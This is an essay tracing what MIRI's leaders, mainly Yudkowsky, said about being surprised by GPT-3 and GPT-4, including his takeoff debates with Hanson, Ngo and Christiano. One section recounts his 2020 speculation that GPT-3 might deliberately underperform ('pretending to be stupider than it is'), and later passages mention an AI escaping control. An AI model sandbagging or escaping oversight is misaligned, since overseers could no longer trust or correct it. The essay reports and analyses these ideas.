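# What MIRI's Leaders Said About Being Surprised by GPT-3 and GPT-4

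## Who spoke, and what they had expected of AI before GPT-3

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, best known for warning that advanced AI will probably kill everyone unless its makers first learn to control what it pursues. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. OpenAI released the language models GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, and both could do more than many people in AI had expected. Yudkowsky said publicly that GPT-4 had exceeded his expectations. People have since argued about what he conceded and what it implies for MIRI's warnings.

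In 2006 MIRI was asking for money on its website to build a self-improving AI, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of an old debate discussed below. By early 2023 Yudkowsky had very different aims. When the hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, ask him in the *Full Transcript* of their interview what he would do with total control over AI research for the decade, he begins with shutting down the big clusters of chips on which companies train their models.

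Yudkowsky was a researcher at MIRI throughout these years and by far its most prolific public voice. Nate Soares was its executive director for nearly all of the period and became its president in October 2023. Soares said far less in public about particular models than Yudkowsky did, so most of the evidence about what MIRI's leaders expected is about Yudkowsky. Rob Bensinger handled the institute's communications.

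Several of the people they argued with worked outside MIRI. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Richard Ngo was at OpenAI when he and Yudkowsky had a long written conversation in 2021. Gwern Branwen is a pseudonymous independent writer who saw early how much GPT-3 mattered.

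### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) arranged in layers. Its basic training consists of predicting the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of one. After each prediction, an algorithm compares it with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the parameters to improve it. After an enormous number of rounds, the network can write by predicting a piece, adding it to the text, and predicting again.

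GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had nearly the same design but 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many. Both are transformers, a kind of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, in which each layer lets every word draw on the words before it. The largest GPT-2 had 48 layers, while GPT-3 had 96 much wider ones.

Yudkowsky uses "stack more layers" to mean, roughly, making an existing network bigger and training it on more text, without adding new ideas. The phrase was already a joke among people who follow the field. Gwern Branwen put a misspelt version under a picture of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020).

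People noticed that GPT-3 could pick up a task from the prompt. A user could type three English sentences with their French translations, then a fourth English sentence, and the model would translate it. It could do arithmetic, anagrams and SAT analogy questions the same way, with no further training. Nobody had designed this ability into the network. Branwen says he was surprised too. Results from other large models had led him to think that the gains were already tailing off, and that by about 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify scaling further.

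GPT-3's error in next-word prediction did not surprise OpenAI. Its researchers had found that this error falls along a power law, so that every tenfold increase in size cuts it by about the same fraction, and GPT-3 landed roughly on that curve. But the power law doesn't predict which abilities a model gains as its error falls, so in 2020 a person could have predicted GPT-3's error correctly without knowing what it would be able to do. Branwen thought nothing in the standard test scores would have led anyone to expect its jokes or its mostly working JavaScript tutorials.

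Branwen took GPT-3 as support for the scaling hypothesis. In his version, intelligence is just simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a scale nobody had yet reached, and networks will keep getting more intelligent as growing computing power makes that scale possible. The usual view, which much of AI research assumed, was that general abilities need complicated architectures and clever algorithms.

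OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It accepted images as well as text, and OpenAI reported that it scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom tenth. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or architecture. This makes Yudkowsky's later remarks about stacking layers harder to assess, because nobody outside the company could tell how much of the improvement came from size and how much from new ideas.

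### The debate with Hanson

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. They debated this in blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011, and the book also includes a technical report that Yudkowsky wrote in 2013.

Yudkowsky expected a "foom", in which one AI would at some point become "way the hell smarter than anything else around" within weeks or hours. It would then invent in a short time what would take people decades. This is now usually called fast takeoff.

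He argued, roughly, that most of the gap between the AI of 2008 and a superhuman AI was a matter of algorithms. A program good enough at AI research could find better algorithms for itself, and each improvement would help it find the next. It wouldn't have to wait for new hardware, so little in the outside world would slow it down. Other projects would gain little from its improvements, because AI projects differ so much in design that an improvement to one is of little use to another. A single project, which the two men called a "brain in a box in a basement" in 2011, could therefore overtake the rest of the world.

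Hanson disagreed with nearly every step. He thought that large insights are rare and that useful tools depend on thousands of small ones, accumulated across a whole community of builders and users. He also expected the variety of designs to shrink, as it does in most young technologies, and argued that people would then share improvements easily. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the change Hanson had in mind to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, where each invention gives people a starting point for the next.

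The gradual view is usually called slow takeoff, a rise spread over years with visible steps along the way. Christiano later defended a version of it against Yudkowsky. The word "slow" is a little misleading, because Hanson also thought that an economy with machine minds would grow far faster than today's. He claimed that the whole system would speed up together, with no single AI leaving the others behind.

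They also had different machines in mind. Yudkowsky imagined a compact one whose power came from its architecture. In 2011 he put the number of missing insights at about ten, and said it might be only one or two. He doubted that a program could do humanlike work in biology without being a whole mind that could learn many other jobs as well. With the right architecture, such a mind would need little of what humanity had written down, because it could work most of that out for itself.

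Hanson thought it slightly more likely that the first machine intelligences would be emulations, detailed scans of human brains running on computers. Among AI projects, he admired Cyc, whose staff had spent decades entering facts about the world by hand, because he believed that what a mind knows matters more than how it is designed. By 2011 he was less sure about Cyc, but he still gave new architectures little credit for recent progress. He argued that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough for people to run old methods with more computing power, and he attributed most of the big recent successes to a better ability to combine many small contributions.

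Neither picture looks much like GPT-3. Its design is simple, as one might expect if a few insights are enough, but it needed a huge amount of human writing and computing power, which seems closer to Hanson's view. People who later judged the debate disagreed about who had won.

### What Yudkowsky expected of larger networks

In interviews in the spring of 2023 Yudkowsky recalled that he used to go around saying that stacking more transformer layers would not lead all the way to general intelligence. Few dated statements from before 2020 show him saying it. That may be partly a matter of the calendar, since the transformer dates from 2017 and the first GPT from 2018, which left him about two years in which to make the prediction before GPT-3 arrived. (Whether he had also written off neural networks in general in 2008 is a separate quarrel.)

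The earlier record does include a strong view about hardware, in passages that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* collects with page numbers. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer of that year, maybe even one from 1996. In the 2013 report he expected better algorithms to matter more than extra hardware during an intelligence explosion. He cited human evolution in support. Our brains are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he thought most of the difference between the two species was almost certainly in the algorithms. He couldn't rule out that some large agency would build AI on huge amounts of hardware from the start, though he found that case hard to analyse.

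The 2023 recollection fits these views, since it would be odd for someone who held them to expect general intelligence to come mainly from buying more chips. But a person could believe that a brilliant program would need very little hardware and also that a crude program would eventually reach general intelligence with enough hardware. The 2008 and 2013 passages show that Yudkowsky held the first belief, but not what he thought about the second.

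In 2017, Yudkowsky also commented on AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, without training on any human games. He pointed out that it played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and wrote that this looked far more like his side of the 2008 debate than Hanson's. Hanson replied that it was a very small piece of evidence, because his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly. Yudkowsky's comment shows how little he thought an AI would need from human culture, but it has no direct bearing on what a bigger language model could do.

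The evidence is thinnest for another expectation sometimes credited to Yudkowsky, that an intelligence would consist of several specialised parts. The closest support seems to be a remark he made to Ngo in 2021, after GPT-3. He recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no cortex for designing cars, and that they design cars anyway. On this picture, a mind has distinct parts that together handle jobs none of them evolved for. He added that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture than the ones he had been defending, and generalised more widely than he had claimed those would. This implies that he had once pictured something more complicated. However, he was recalling the argument some thirteen years later, and the 2023 review reports that a search of the debate book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" did not find the original.

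Doubt about how far language models would go is better documented just before GPT-4 than before GPT-3. In the Bankless interview, when GPT-4 was still a rumour, Yudkowsky called GPT-3 a big leap forward and said he didn't think this line of technology would end the world, though maybe it would by something like GPT-7. He hoped the technology would level off with the current generation or the next, but said this was not his prediction.

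### Admission and vindication

People who had opinions before a surprising result can say quite different things about it afterwards, and those things are easy to confuse. Suppose two engineers guess how far a new electric van will go on one charge. Ada says 200 kilometres and Ben says 100, but the van goes 400.

Ada might say, "I said 200, and I was wrong. I misjudged the battery." This admission of surprise is useful because she names the belief that failed, so other people can ask what else she had based on it.

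Ada might instead say, "Ben said 100. The van came out on my side of the argument, further out than I had dared to go." This claim of vindication is true, and it is the relevant thing to say if the only question is whether to trust Ada or Ben about vans. But her own estimate was still off by 200 kilometres. Yudkowsky's comment on AlphaGo Zero is also a claim of vindication, since it is about how he had done against Hanson.

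Or she might say, "The manufacturer kept the battery secret. Nobody could have known." If she is right, neither engineer should lose much credit for getting the figure wrong, but then it's unclear why she was willing to give one.

Ada could make all three statements without contradicting herself, but each needs a different check. To check the admission, we look for the belief she has given up and any change in what she now expects. The claim of vindication depends on whether Ben really said 100 and whether he is the right person to compare her with, since a third engineer may have said 350. The claim that nobody could have known is false if somebody did know. In the case of GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers had the error curve in advance, but not a list of what the model would be able to do.

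## What MIRI researchers said about GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

In July 2020, about two months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, people with early access were sharing demonstrations of what it could do. In one, it wrote the code for a working app from a short description. Yudkowsky commented on Twitter that nobody had trained GPT-3 on this problem specifically, and claimed "this case and trend as a substantial victory" of his model over Robin Hanson's. He asked whether Hanson disputed that the demonstration should move people at least a little towards Yudkowsky's side.

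GPT-3 probably should move Hanson toward Yudkowsky's view on the narrow point of generality. Hanson had argued that useful tools rest on thousands of small insights, so one would expect a program that writes apps to contain a lot of work specific to writing apps, and GPT-3 contained none. But its training text included plenty of code that people had put online, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. So Yudkowsky seems right about the direction of the update, but its size is much less clear, and he didn't ask Hanson about that.

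He also didn't say whether he had expected GPT-3 to do this. He had been more forthcoming about AlphaGo in 2017, when he said that he wouldn't have predicted it and would have lost money betting against the speed of its gains, because reality had turned out more extreme than his side of the debate with Hanson.

The words "We didn't expect this", which people sometimes connect with the tweet, were written by a commenter on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded and where much of this argument took place. The commenter was spelling out the argument Yudkowsky might have had in mind, and presented it as a personal reading. The commenter inferred from GPT-3 that abilities rise very quickly with computing power, and that companies can build highly useful systems whose alignment nobody can guarantee, and concluded that GPT-3 makes AI look more dangerous. This goes a good deal further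 than the tweet, which was about Hanson, though Yudkowsky may well have agreed with it.

### Was GPT-3 hiding what it could do?

That summer Yudkowsky also wrote a Twitter thread about GPT-3's apparent failure to recognise balanced parentheses. A string is balanced if its brackets pair up, with each opening bracket before its closing one, so "( ) ( )" is balanced and ") (" is not. Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the Tezos blockchain, had been using AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. The player types what their character says or does, and the model writes what happens next. Breitman's character tried to teach another character, John, to recognise balanced strings.

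John did poorly. By one reader's count, he got 18 of 32 answers right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 30% of the time.

The obvious explanation is that GPT-3 couldn't do the task, or couldn't do it with that prompt. Yudkowsky suggested that GPT-3 might instead have recognised the pattern and still written the wrong answer, because it predicts how a text will continue, and after a story has shown John struggling, the most likely next line is another mistake. He said this could possibly be the first case of an AI "pretending to be stupider than it is", though he didn't want to sound alarms prematurely. It scared him most that nobody could tell which explanation was true, because nobody knew what GPT-3 was "thinking".

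He offered OpenAI $1,000 if it could settle the matter for that particular run, and said he expected the money to go unclaimed. He would not pay for merely showing that GPT-3 never learned to balance brackets that complicated, however people prompted it, which he said would settle the question in a less interesting way. If OpenAI couldn't claim the money, he wanted the company to record the inputs and random numbers behind each run so that people could reproduce it and, more importantly, to develop ways of seeing what goes on inside such models.

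Some LessWrong readers tested whether the model could handle balanced brackets. One spent days trying AI Dungeon prompts that involved mathematicians and textbooks, and even offered a character $1,000 to learn. A simulated calculator that printed "BALANCED" or "UNBALANCED" worked better at first, but then it made mistakes too. When the reader had a mathematician in the story write out examples, the model produced an endless string of opening brackets. The reader concluded that the model was behaving like autocomplete and that Yudkowsky was making an "outrageously one-sided demand for rigor".

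Other readers got different results. One used a more suitable prompt and got correct answers on four short strings on the first try. Another found that GPT-3 could repair the brackets in code such as f(f(f(x))) but did badly on brackets alone. These results fit the idea that John's character held GPT-3 back, but they fit equally well with GPT-3 having only a patchy grasp of the task.

One commenter proposed a cleaner test. GPT-3 assigns a probability to any continuation, so a researcher could write a right and a wrong answer and compare their probabilities, first after a prompt with a clever character and then after a prompt with a slow one. If the right answer were much more likely after the clever character's prompt, the role would clearly be affecting the result. Even so, this would not clearly show that the network had computed the right answer and then suppressed it.

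The details of Breitman's run count somewhat against the idea. He had edited out places where the model made the teacher say false things too, even though the teacher was supposed to know the rule. Breitman didn't think GPT-3 had pretended anything. He attributed much of this to the game, since a model asked to play somebody's stoner friend will predict that the friend doesn't know the answer.

Nobody seems to have collected the money. *Bounties & Prizes (active)*, Bird Concept and plex's page of open offers on LessWrong, still listed the offer five years later. This is weak evidence, because the page relies on whoever posts a bounty to mark it as closed.

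Yudkowsky's thread expressed ignorance of what GPT-3 could do, though it's easy to mistake for an admission of surprise. He took it for granted that GPT-3 could "seemingly" write code and multiply five-digit numbers, and he thought it might be able to do more than it showed, but he didn't say that any of this exceeded his expectations. Several commenters didn't see what was strange, since a model that imitates text will imitate wrong answers when the text calls for them.

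### The admission to Ngo

In late 2021 MIRI began publishing a series of long written conversations about AI. Yudkowsky's conversations with Richard Ngo contain his fullest account in these years of what he had got wrong. Ngo asked how much Paul Christiano's arguments for gradual progress had changed Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky said he didn't remember them changing his views at all, but that he had shifted a lot in response to AlphaZero, the version of DeepMind's Go program that also taught itself chess, and to "the entire deep learning revolution", the run of successes with many-layered networks since about 2012.

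Ngo and Yudkowsky then discussed the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky said he had focused on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI keeps making itself better at improving itself, because it was an interesting way for abilities to grow and his strongest answer to Hanson. He had missed that Hanson's objections could fail sooner, through "rapid scaling and generalization in a more boring way". He compared this to a start-up that worries about how its app will handle a million users but fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app, even though its reasoning about the million users may have been sound.

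Yudkowsky also explained the mistake. He said he had let himself be influenced by Hanson's audience, which had nodded along seriously in 2008. He thought about how Hanson might be right and how to persuade people, and too little about how reality might differ from his own view in the opposite direction from Hanson's. If he had been arguing with someone who expected faster progress than he did, he said, he might at least have had the chance to be explicitly wrong about it.

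Ngo wasn't satisfied with the distinction between a wrong argument and a correct argument about the wrong subject. In his view, people can use an argument about self-improvement to predict what will happen only if nothing else comes first and makes it much less relevant. Yudkowsky had left that premise unstated, and Ngo said that including it makes the correct argument incorrect. Yudkowsky replied "Sure" and added that he had since learned to state such premises explicitly. But he still accepted the original argument for the case it was about, and still thought that a sufficiently smart AI that escaped control would go foom. He also volunteered that if he was wrong about other things, he might well be wrong in similar ways.

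This is a real admission, in which Yudkowsky named what he had overlooked, gave a reason for it, and accepted that the same fault might affect his other views. In another of the conversations he wrote that AI based on deep learning had scaled and generalised "much faster and earlier" over the 2010s than he had argued to Hanson. But both times he was talking about a decade of progress. He didn't single out GPT-3, which was more than a year old by then and part of the same trend.

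### What he thought GPT-3 had and lacked

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3 by name when they talked again. Ngo asked how strongly its abilities, which he called shallow pattern-memorisation, favoured Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky called them "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", which he thought was close to Christiano's. Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI while it built GPT-3, and left to co-found the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky credited Amodei because he seemed to be the person who had made something like an advance prediction.

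This concession matters more than its wording suggests, because Yudkowsky made it to people who had expected more from scaling than he did. When he claimed a victory in 2020, he was comparing himself with Hanson. Here he faced a harder comparison, with Amodei, and granted that GPT-3 somewhat favored Amodei's view.

Yudkowsky immediately added that GPT-3 wasn't enough to convince him that people could extend the same design to 300 trillion parameters, train it on 10 trillion samples, and get something equal to a human. That is about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3 has. The figures echoed a forecast from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, which had estimated the cost of human-level AI partly by analogy with the human brain. Yudkowsky thought the analogy was worthless. He said he had specific ideas about how to reach general intelligence that were not just stacking more layers,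 but he wouldn't share them because correct ideas of that kind would be dangerous to publish.

Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions, from around 2008 to 2015, of what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky answered, "not especially that come to mind", and said that on his model he wasn't supposed to know such things except in rare flashes. It is hard to say how far GPT-3 differed from his expectations, because he had a general picture but apparently no forecast of particular abilities.

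Most of what Yudkowsky said about GPT-3's abilities came from an argument with Ngo over how it compared with people. Ngo suggested that it might already talk about advanced science more cogently than someone at the 10th percentile of human intelligence. Yudkowsky thought this was far too generous. When Ngo asked what such a person could do that GPT-3 couldn't, he replied, "make sense... at all?" He accepted that GPT-3 was better read and had a real advantage in breadth. But he called its thinking "subhumanly shallow" and said its breadth didn't amount to much without the depth that even such a person had.

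Ngo wanted to test this by giving people an economics textbook for a month and then quizzing them and GPT-3 on inflation and prices. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook. For a fair comparison, he said, the person should read a thousand arguments about inflation from Reddit, write some more, and have somebody judge whether they sounded real. He preferred multiplication as a test. He said a lot of people at the 10th percentile could learn to multiply six-digit numbers if the pay was good enough, and would then easily beat GPT-3. A year earlier, in the thread about John, he had mentioned that GPT-3 could seemingly multiply.

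Ngo then asked about a future GPT that could hold its own in a debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky said that it could do this and still have no ability to do science, if its points were ones it had read on the internet. He compared it to somebody with a very good memory who happened to read the same argument yesterday and is fairly good at paraphrasing. Ngo remarked that a similar answer about machine-written scientific papers wasn't unreasonable but made it harder to find tests on which the two of them would disagree. That seems fair, since a critic could have shown Yudkowsky a much more fluent model in 2021 without addressing what he thought GPT-3 was missing.

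Yudkowsky had long thought that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein was tiny compared with the whole range of possible minds, so an AI would cross it quickly. He now thought the gap was a little wider, because DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best players. But he still expected AI without real general intelligence to stop improving before it reached the village idiot's level, which Ngo called a strong prediction. Yudkowsky also said it would be quite weird to have a long period in which AIs could converse like people and run their own companies but weren't much good at science.

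### "Caught flatfooted"

Yudkowsky also argued with Christiano in 2021, and the tone was sharper. At one point he spoke dismissively of people who had believed Hanson in 2008 and were then "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

Christiano called this frustrating and condescending, and also thought it was wrong. He found AlphaGo very unsurprising, and said GPT-3 felt "much (much) closer to my mainline than to Eliezer's", where "mainline" means the future each had thought most likely. He guessed that if he and Yudkowsky disagreed, it was because Yudkowsky was worse at predicting progress in machine learning. He admitted that it was hard to tell who had been surprised unless people stated their predictions beforehand, and challenged Yudkowsky to start doing so.

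Yudkowsky softened a little, saying that he considered Christiano more clueful than the early effective altruists who had gone along with Hanson, and that he didn't count Amodei among them either. But he thought people needed to say in advance, ideally where others could see, that GPT-3 wouldn't surprise them, not just claim it afterwards. He gave Amodei some credit for doing so.

By this standard, the exchange gives little support to either man. Christiano's case rests mainly on what he and others remembered. Ngo recalled that Christiano had been optimistic about language when the two met at OpenAI in the summer of 2018, though Ngo didn't know how far OpenAI's private work on GPT-2 had got by then. Christiano said he had long expected powerful systems to learn mostly by imitating short stretches of human behaviour, and had moved from theory into practical machine learning because of this.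 These recollections are a decent reason to believe GPT-3 fit his views better than Yudkowsky's, but they aren't a forecast that anyone can look up.

Yudkowsky's claim against Hanson is better supported than the jibe about people who were caught flatfooted. He and Hanson published their debate in 2008, so anyone can compare it with what happened. The jibe doesn't refer to any particular prediction, and the man who took offence at it said that GPT-3 hadn't surprised him.

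Besides arguing about who had been surprised, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about GPT-3 itself. Christiano didn't feel that it was missing any "core of generality". He expected models like it to improve smoothly to human level, with crude versions of reasoning and research ability appearing over the next five years. Yudkowsky said he suspected that their underlying views differed greatly on this. When Christiano pressed him for something concrete, he guessed that GPT-3 predicted text well enough to contain the understanding needed to translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker. He thought that roughly 170 billion parameters would probably be enough, with no important change to the architecture, once somebody worked out how to train for it, but he couldn't say when that would be.

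This is much more generous to GPT-3 than his remarks to Ngo, though the two are compatible, since somebody can translate fluently and still be unable to do science. In the same passage he said that going beyond GPT-3 in other ways might need key changes to the architecture. So by the end of 2021 he seems to have thought that stacking layers had already produced more capability than people had managed to use, but probably wouldn't produce the rest.

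### Money and research plans

MIRI also acted as if language models mattered. In November 2021 Soares announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which offered $200,000 in prizes for the first pieces of a new dataset and $1 million more for anyone who could produce it on a larger scale. The dataset would consist of long text adventures, like those in AI Dungeon, in which the writer also recorded the thinking behind each passage. MIRI hoped a model trained on them would learn to write out its own thoughts as it went, so that people could read them. This was one possible approach to the problem Yudkowsky had raised the year before, that nobody could tell whether GPT-3 knew the answers that John got wrong.

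*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, an essay from around January 2022 by a sceptic about scaling, says that MIRI had been fairly public about shifting towards aligning transformers because of OpenAI's work. It also says that Yudkowsky had privately told the essayist that some later GPT plus "a few other things" could lead to AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity's existence. This is second-hand, and the essay gives no details of the shift. But the private remark fits what Yudkowsky had told Ngo, with the "few other things" corresponding to the ideas he wouldn't publish.

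MIRI had expected general intelligence to come from compact, elegant programs, but in 2021 it offered over a million dollars for training text. At the least, its leaders thought that language models were worth a serious effort. MIRI may have made the offer because events had surprised it, or because everybody else was already working on transformers and it wanted to be useful to them. Only what MIRI's people said about their own expectations can show which.

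### What Soares said

Soares addressed the older expectations in 2022 in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a reply to Ngo, who had criticised Yudkowsky for spending so much time on the subject. Soares outlined and edited the post, and Bensinger expanded it. The post opens with a warning that its tone felt defensive.

They answered that MIRI had talked about self-improvement so much because of the people it was arguing with. Some thought Moore's law would continue as before even after AI could do AI research, and Hanson doubted that a superintelligence could outstrip the rest of humanity. Self-improvement was a good reply to both. Before deep learning, one of Yudkowsky's top guesses was "seed AI", a program that understands and rewrites its own source code, but they didn't think this was the main reason MIRI had discussed self-improvement so much. They said the big update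 of the past decade was learning that people might "fumble their way" to an AI that can do crazy things before it does much to improve itself.

That is a mild admission of sorts, and it is in slight tension with what Yudkowsky had told Ngo. He said he had always presented self-improvement as the way AI would get far beyond human level, never as the way it would reach human level. If seed AI was a top guess, he once thought it a likely route to human level too, regardless of what he argued in public.

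Christiano pressed the point in the comments by bringing up coding, the ability Yudkowsky had celebrated in 2020. Yudkowsky had often suggested in his older writing that an AI would be far better at programming than people, because people have no part of the brain made for code. But the systems that could write code by 2022 had learned to do it in much the same style as people and with the same tools, and they were mediocre at it. To Christiano this looked like one more step in a gradual process, where AI improves at research at about the same pace as at everything else. So the working app of July 2020 may have supported Yudkowsky against Hanson while also being evidence against Yudkowsky's earlier ideas about how a machine would program.

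Soares replied that his alternative to gradual progress didn't depend much on self-improvement. He said humans had crossed some threshold that chimpanzees hadn't, and he expected that AI could cross a similar one. He guessed that he, Yudkowsky, or both had in the past conflated the threshold for self-improvement with other critical thresholds, and that this had caused the confusion. "Oops, sorry," he wrote. In the same comment he said that the kind of craziness AI had shown so far undermined Hanson's hypotheses as he understood them, though he allowed that he might have misunderstood them. He didn't mention GPT-3 in either remark.

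### How much of it is about GPT-3

Between 2020 and 2022, Yudkowsky claimed vindication and admitted error, but mostly about different things. His claim of vindication was explicitly about GPT-3 and was directed at Hanson. The plainest admissions of error, from him and Soares, were about self-improvement and the progress of deep learning in general.

In his remark to Ngo about car design, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 had outdone the more complicated designs he used to defend. He meant this as a point against Hanson, and it is one. But it also means that someone who had relied on Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate would have expected too little from a network as simple as GPT-3. Together with the credit he gave Amodei, the remark is about as close as he came in these years to saying that GPT-3 had exceeded his expectations. He never named a specific ability that he had expected it to lack,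 and when he compared it with people, he mostly discussed how little it understood.

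## What MIRI researchers said about GPT-4 in 2023

Yudkowsky gave three long podcast interviews in early 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, between the first and the second. Bankless published its interview on 20 February, and Lex Fridman, a computer scientist with a popular podcast, published his on 30 March. Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast was then called The Lunar Society, recorded his on 30 March, the day after *Time* magazine ran an article by Yudkowsky.

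For GPT-4, unlike GPT-3, we can compare what Yudkowsky said a few weeks before the release with what he said about two weeks after it. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft had launched a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, in February, and confirmed on the day of GPT-4's release that the chatbot had been running on an early version of the model. Yudkowsky joked in a question session after the Bankless interview that Bing already had its partisans, so he had probably seen some of GPT-4's output, or at least heard about it, before he knew what it was.

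### What he told Bankless in February

The Bankless hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, started with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched in November 2022. Adams asked how worried people should be about it. Yudkowsky answered "Zero," according to the *Full Transcript*, saying it wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong or really right.

Adams asked how he could know that. Yudkowsky admitted that the model had abilities nobody had found yet. People kept discovering prompts that got more out of it, and somebody had once made an earlier model sound smarter by telling it that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky. But he said each discovery was a far smaller step than taking over the world would require. He also argued that where the model predicted badly, it probably lacked the ability it needed, because OpenAI had trained it so hard to predict the next line a person would write that it would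 already be using any ability that helped.

In 2020 he had worried that GPT-3 might be able to correctly answer the questions that John, the character in the text adventure, got wrong. By 2023, though, he was willing to use a language model's failures to set a limit on what it could do. The two arguments are compatible, because a wrong answer from John could be a very good prediction of how the story would continue, while the failures he discussed in 2023 were bad predictions. His limit applied only to ChatGPT, and GPT-4 did not refute it.

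He also thought ChatGPT was less general than a person, but "genuinely ambiguous" compared with a chimpanzee. He said it still couldn't do long multiplication very well unless someone gave it the right instructions. In 2021, he had proposed multiplication to Ngo as the test for showing how far GPT-3 fell short of people.

He thought the technology was good for jobs where being right 80% of the time is enough, but not for driving a car, where it would sometimes crash. He hoped nobody could fix this unreliability and that AI would then stagnate for ten years. But he expected that most of the money pouring into AI would achieve nothing and a little of it would achieve something, and even 1% of $10 billion is a lot of money.

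When Adams asked how long humanity had, Yudkowsky said it could be three years or fifteen, but he didn't really see it being fifty without some giant catastrophe for civilisation. He pointed out that two years before Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor, Fermi had said chain reactions were fifty years away. So in February Yudkowsky doubted that language models would lead to the end of the world, allowed that GPT-7 might, and declined to give a date. These statements are too imprecise for GPT-4 to have clearly contradicted them.

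He also admitted surprise in the interview, in more specific terms than in most of his comments after the release. While explaining that strange things might happen before the end of the world, he said he "did not see ChatGPT coming" or Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. He also hadn't expected AIs to beat people in rap battles before then, especially AIs that were clearly much dumber than people.

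This suggests that he had earlier expected machines to write good verse only when they were smart enough to be dangerous, which would explain why verse from a machine he considered harmless surprised him. He didn't state this belief explicitly or say when he had held it.

Later in the same conversation, Yudkowsky claimed vindication in his old debate with Hanson. He said reality had landed "well to the Yudkowsky side of the Yudkowsky position", but added that Hanson disagreed. He had made the same comparison about GPT-3 in 2020. He also told the hosts that Christiano was the one opponent with a coherent technical view, but didn't say whether Christiano's expectations had been correct.

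### What he told Fridman and Patel in March

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 had gone past the point where he thought the approach behind it would stop. He said he had been wrong about neural networks, and about GPT-4 in particular, and that Gwern Branwen had been more right.

He told Patel much the same, with slightly more hedging, saying that GPT-4 was "a bit beyond in some ways" where he had thought the approach would go. The table lists each admission about AI systems from the three interviews. The last column shows whether he referred to an earlier prediction that somebody could compare with the outcome.

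| Interview | What he had not expected | How specific he was | Earlier prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankless, 20 February | ChatGPT, Stable Diffusion, and AIs that win rap battles while clearly dumber than people | Two named systems and one named ability | None |
| Fridman, 30 March | GPT-4 going past the point where he thought the approach would stop | Overall ability only | He recalled saying that stacking transformer layers would not reach general intelligence, but gave no date |
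| Fridman, 30 March | The success of neural networks in general | Very broad, though he named Branwen as someone who had done better | Old opinions, from memory |
| Fridman, 30 March | GPT-4 being on the edge of general intelligence, with no clear jump | He described the sequence of discoveries he had expected | From memory |
| Patel, recorded 30 March | GPT-4 going further than he expected of stacked layers | "In some ways", which he did not list | His old expectation of stacked layers, with no date |
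| Patel, recorded 30 March | AI spending so long near human level | A length of time, with no figure | From memory |

In every row where he referred to an earlier view, he was relying on memory. People seldom invent past mistakes, so there is no particular reason to doubt that he had said roughly what he remembered. It is harder to tell how large the mistakes were, because someone who remembers predicting that a technology would level off may not remember how confident he was, or at what level he expected it to happen.

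### How much GPT-4 could do

When Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 had passed his expectations, he meant its overall ability. He didn't name specific tasks he had expected it to fail at, such as the bar exam or writing a particular kind of program. He also qualified the remark with "a bit" and "in some ways", so he admitted less than people sometimes report. He was still unimpressed by GPT-4 in absolute terms, and told Patel that it wasn't smart enough to have long, coherent, devious thoughts of its own.

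He had come closest to making a prediction on the record in his 2021 conversation with Ngo, when he said that AI without real general intelligence would stop improving before it reached the level of a village idiot. He also doubted that an enormously larger GPT-3 would equal a human. GPT-4 doesn't refute that doubt, because nobody claimed that it equalled a human at everything.

Yudkowsky's 2021 village-idiot claim is harder to defend. By the end of March he was calling GPT-4 "maybe just barely a general intelligence". If it was one, the claim holds, but a language model had reached general intelligence sooner than he had expected. If it wasn't, a system without general intelligence had probably surpassed the village idiot, at least on paper. He didn't mention the claim in March, though listeners would have learned more from it than from the vaguer statements he remembered making.

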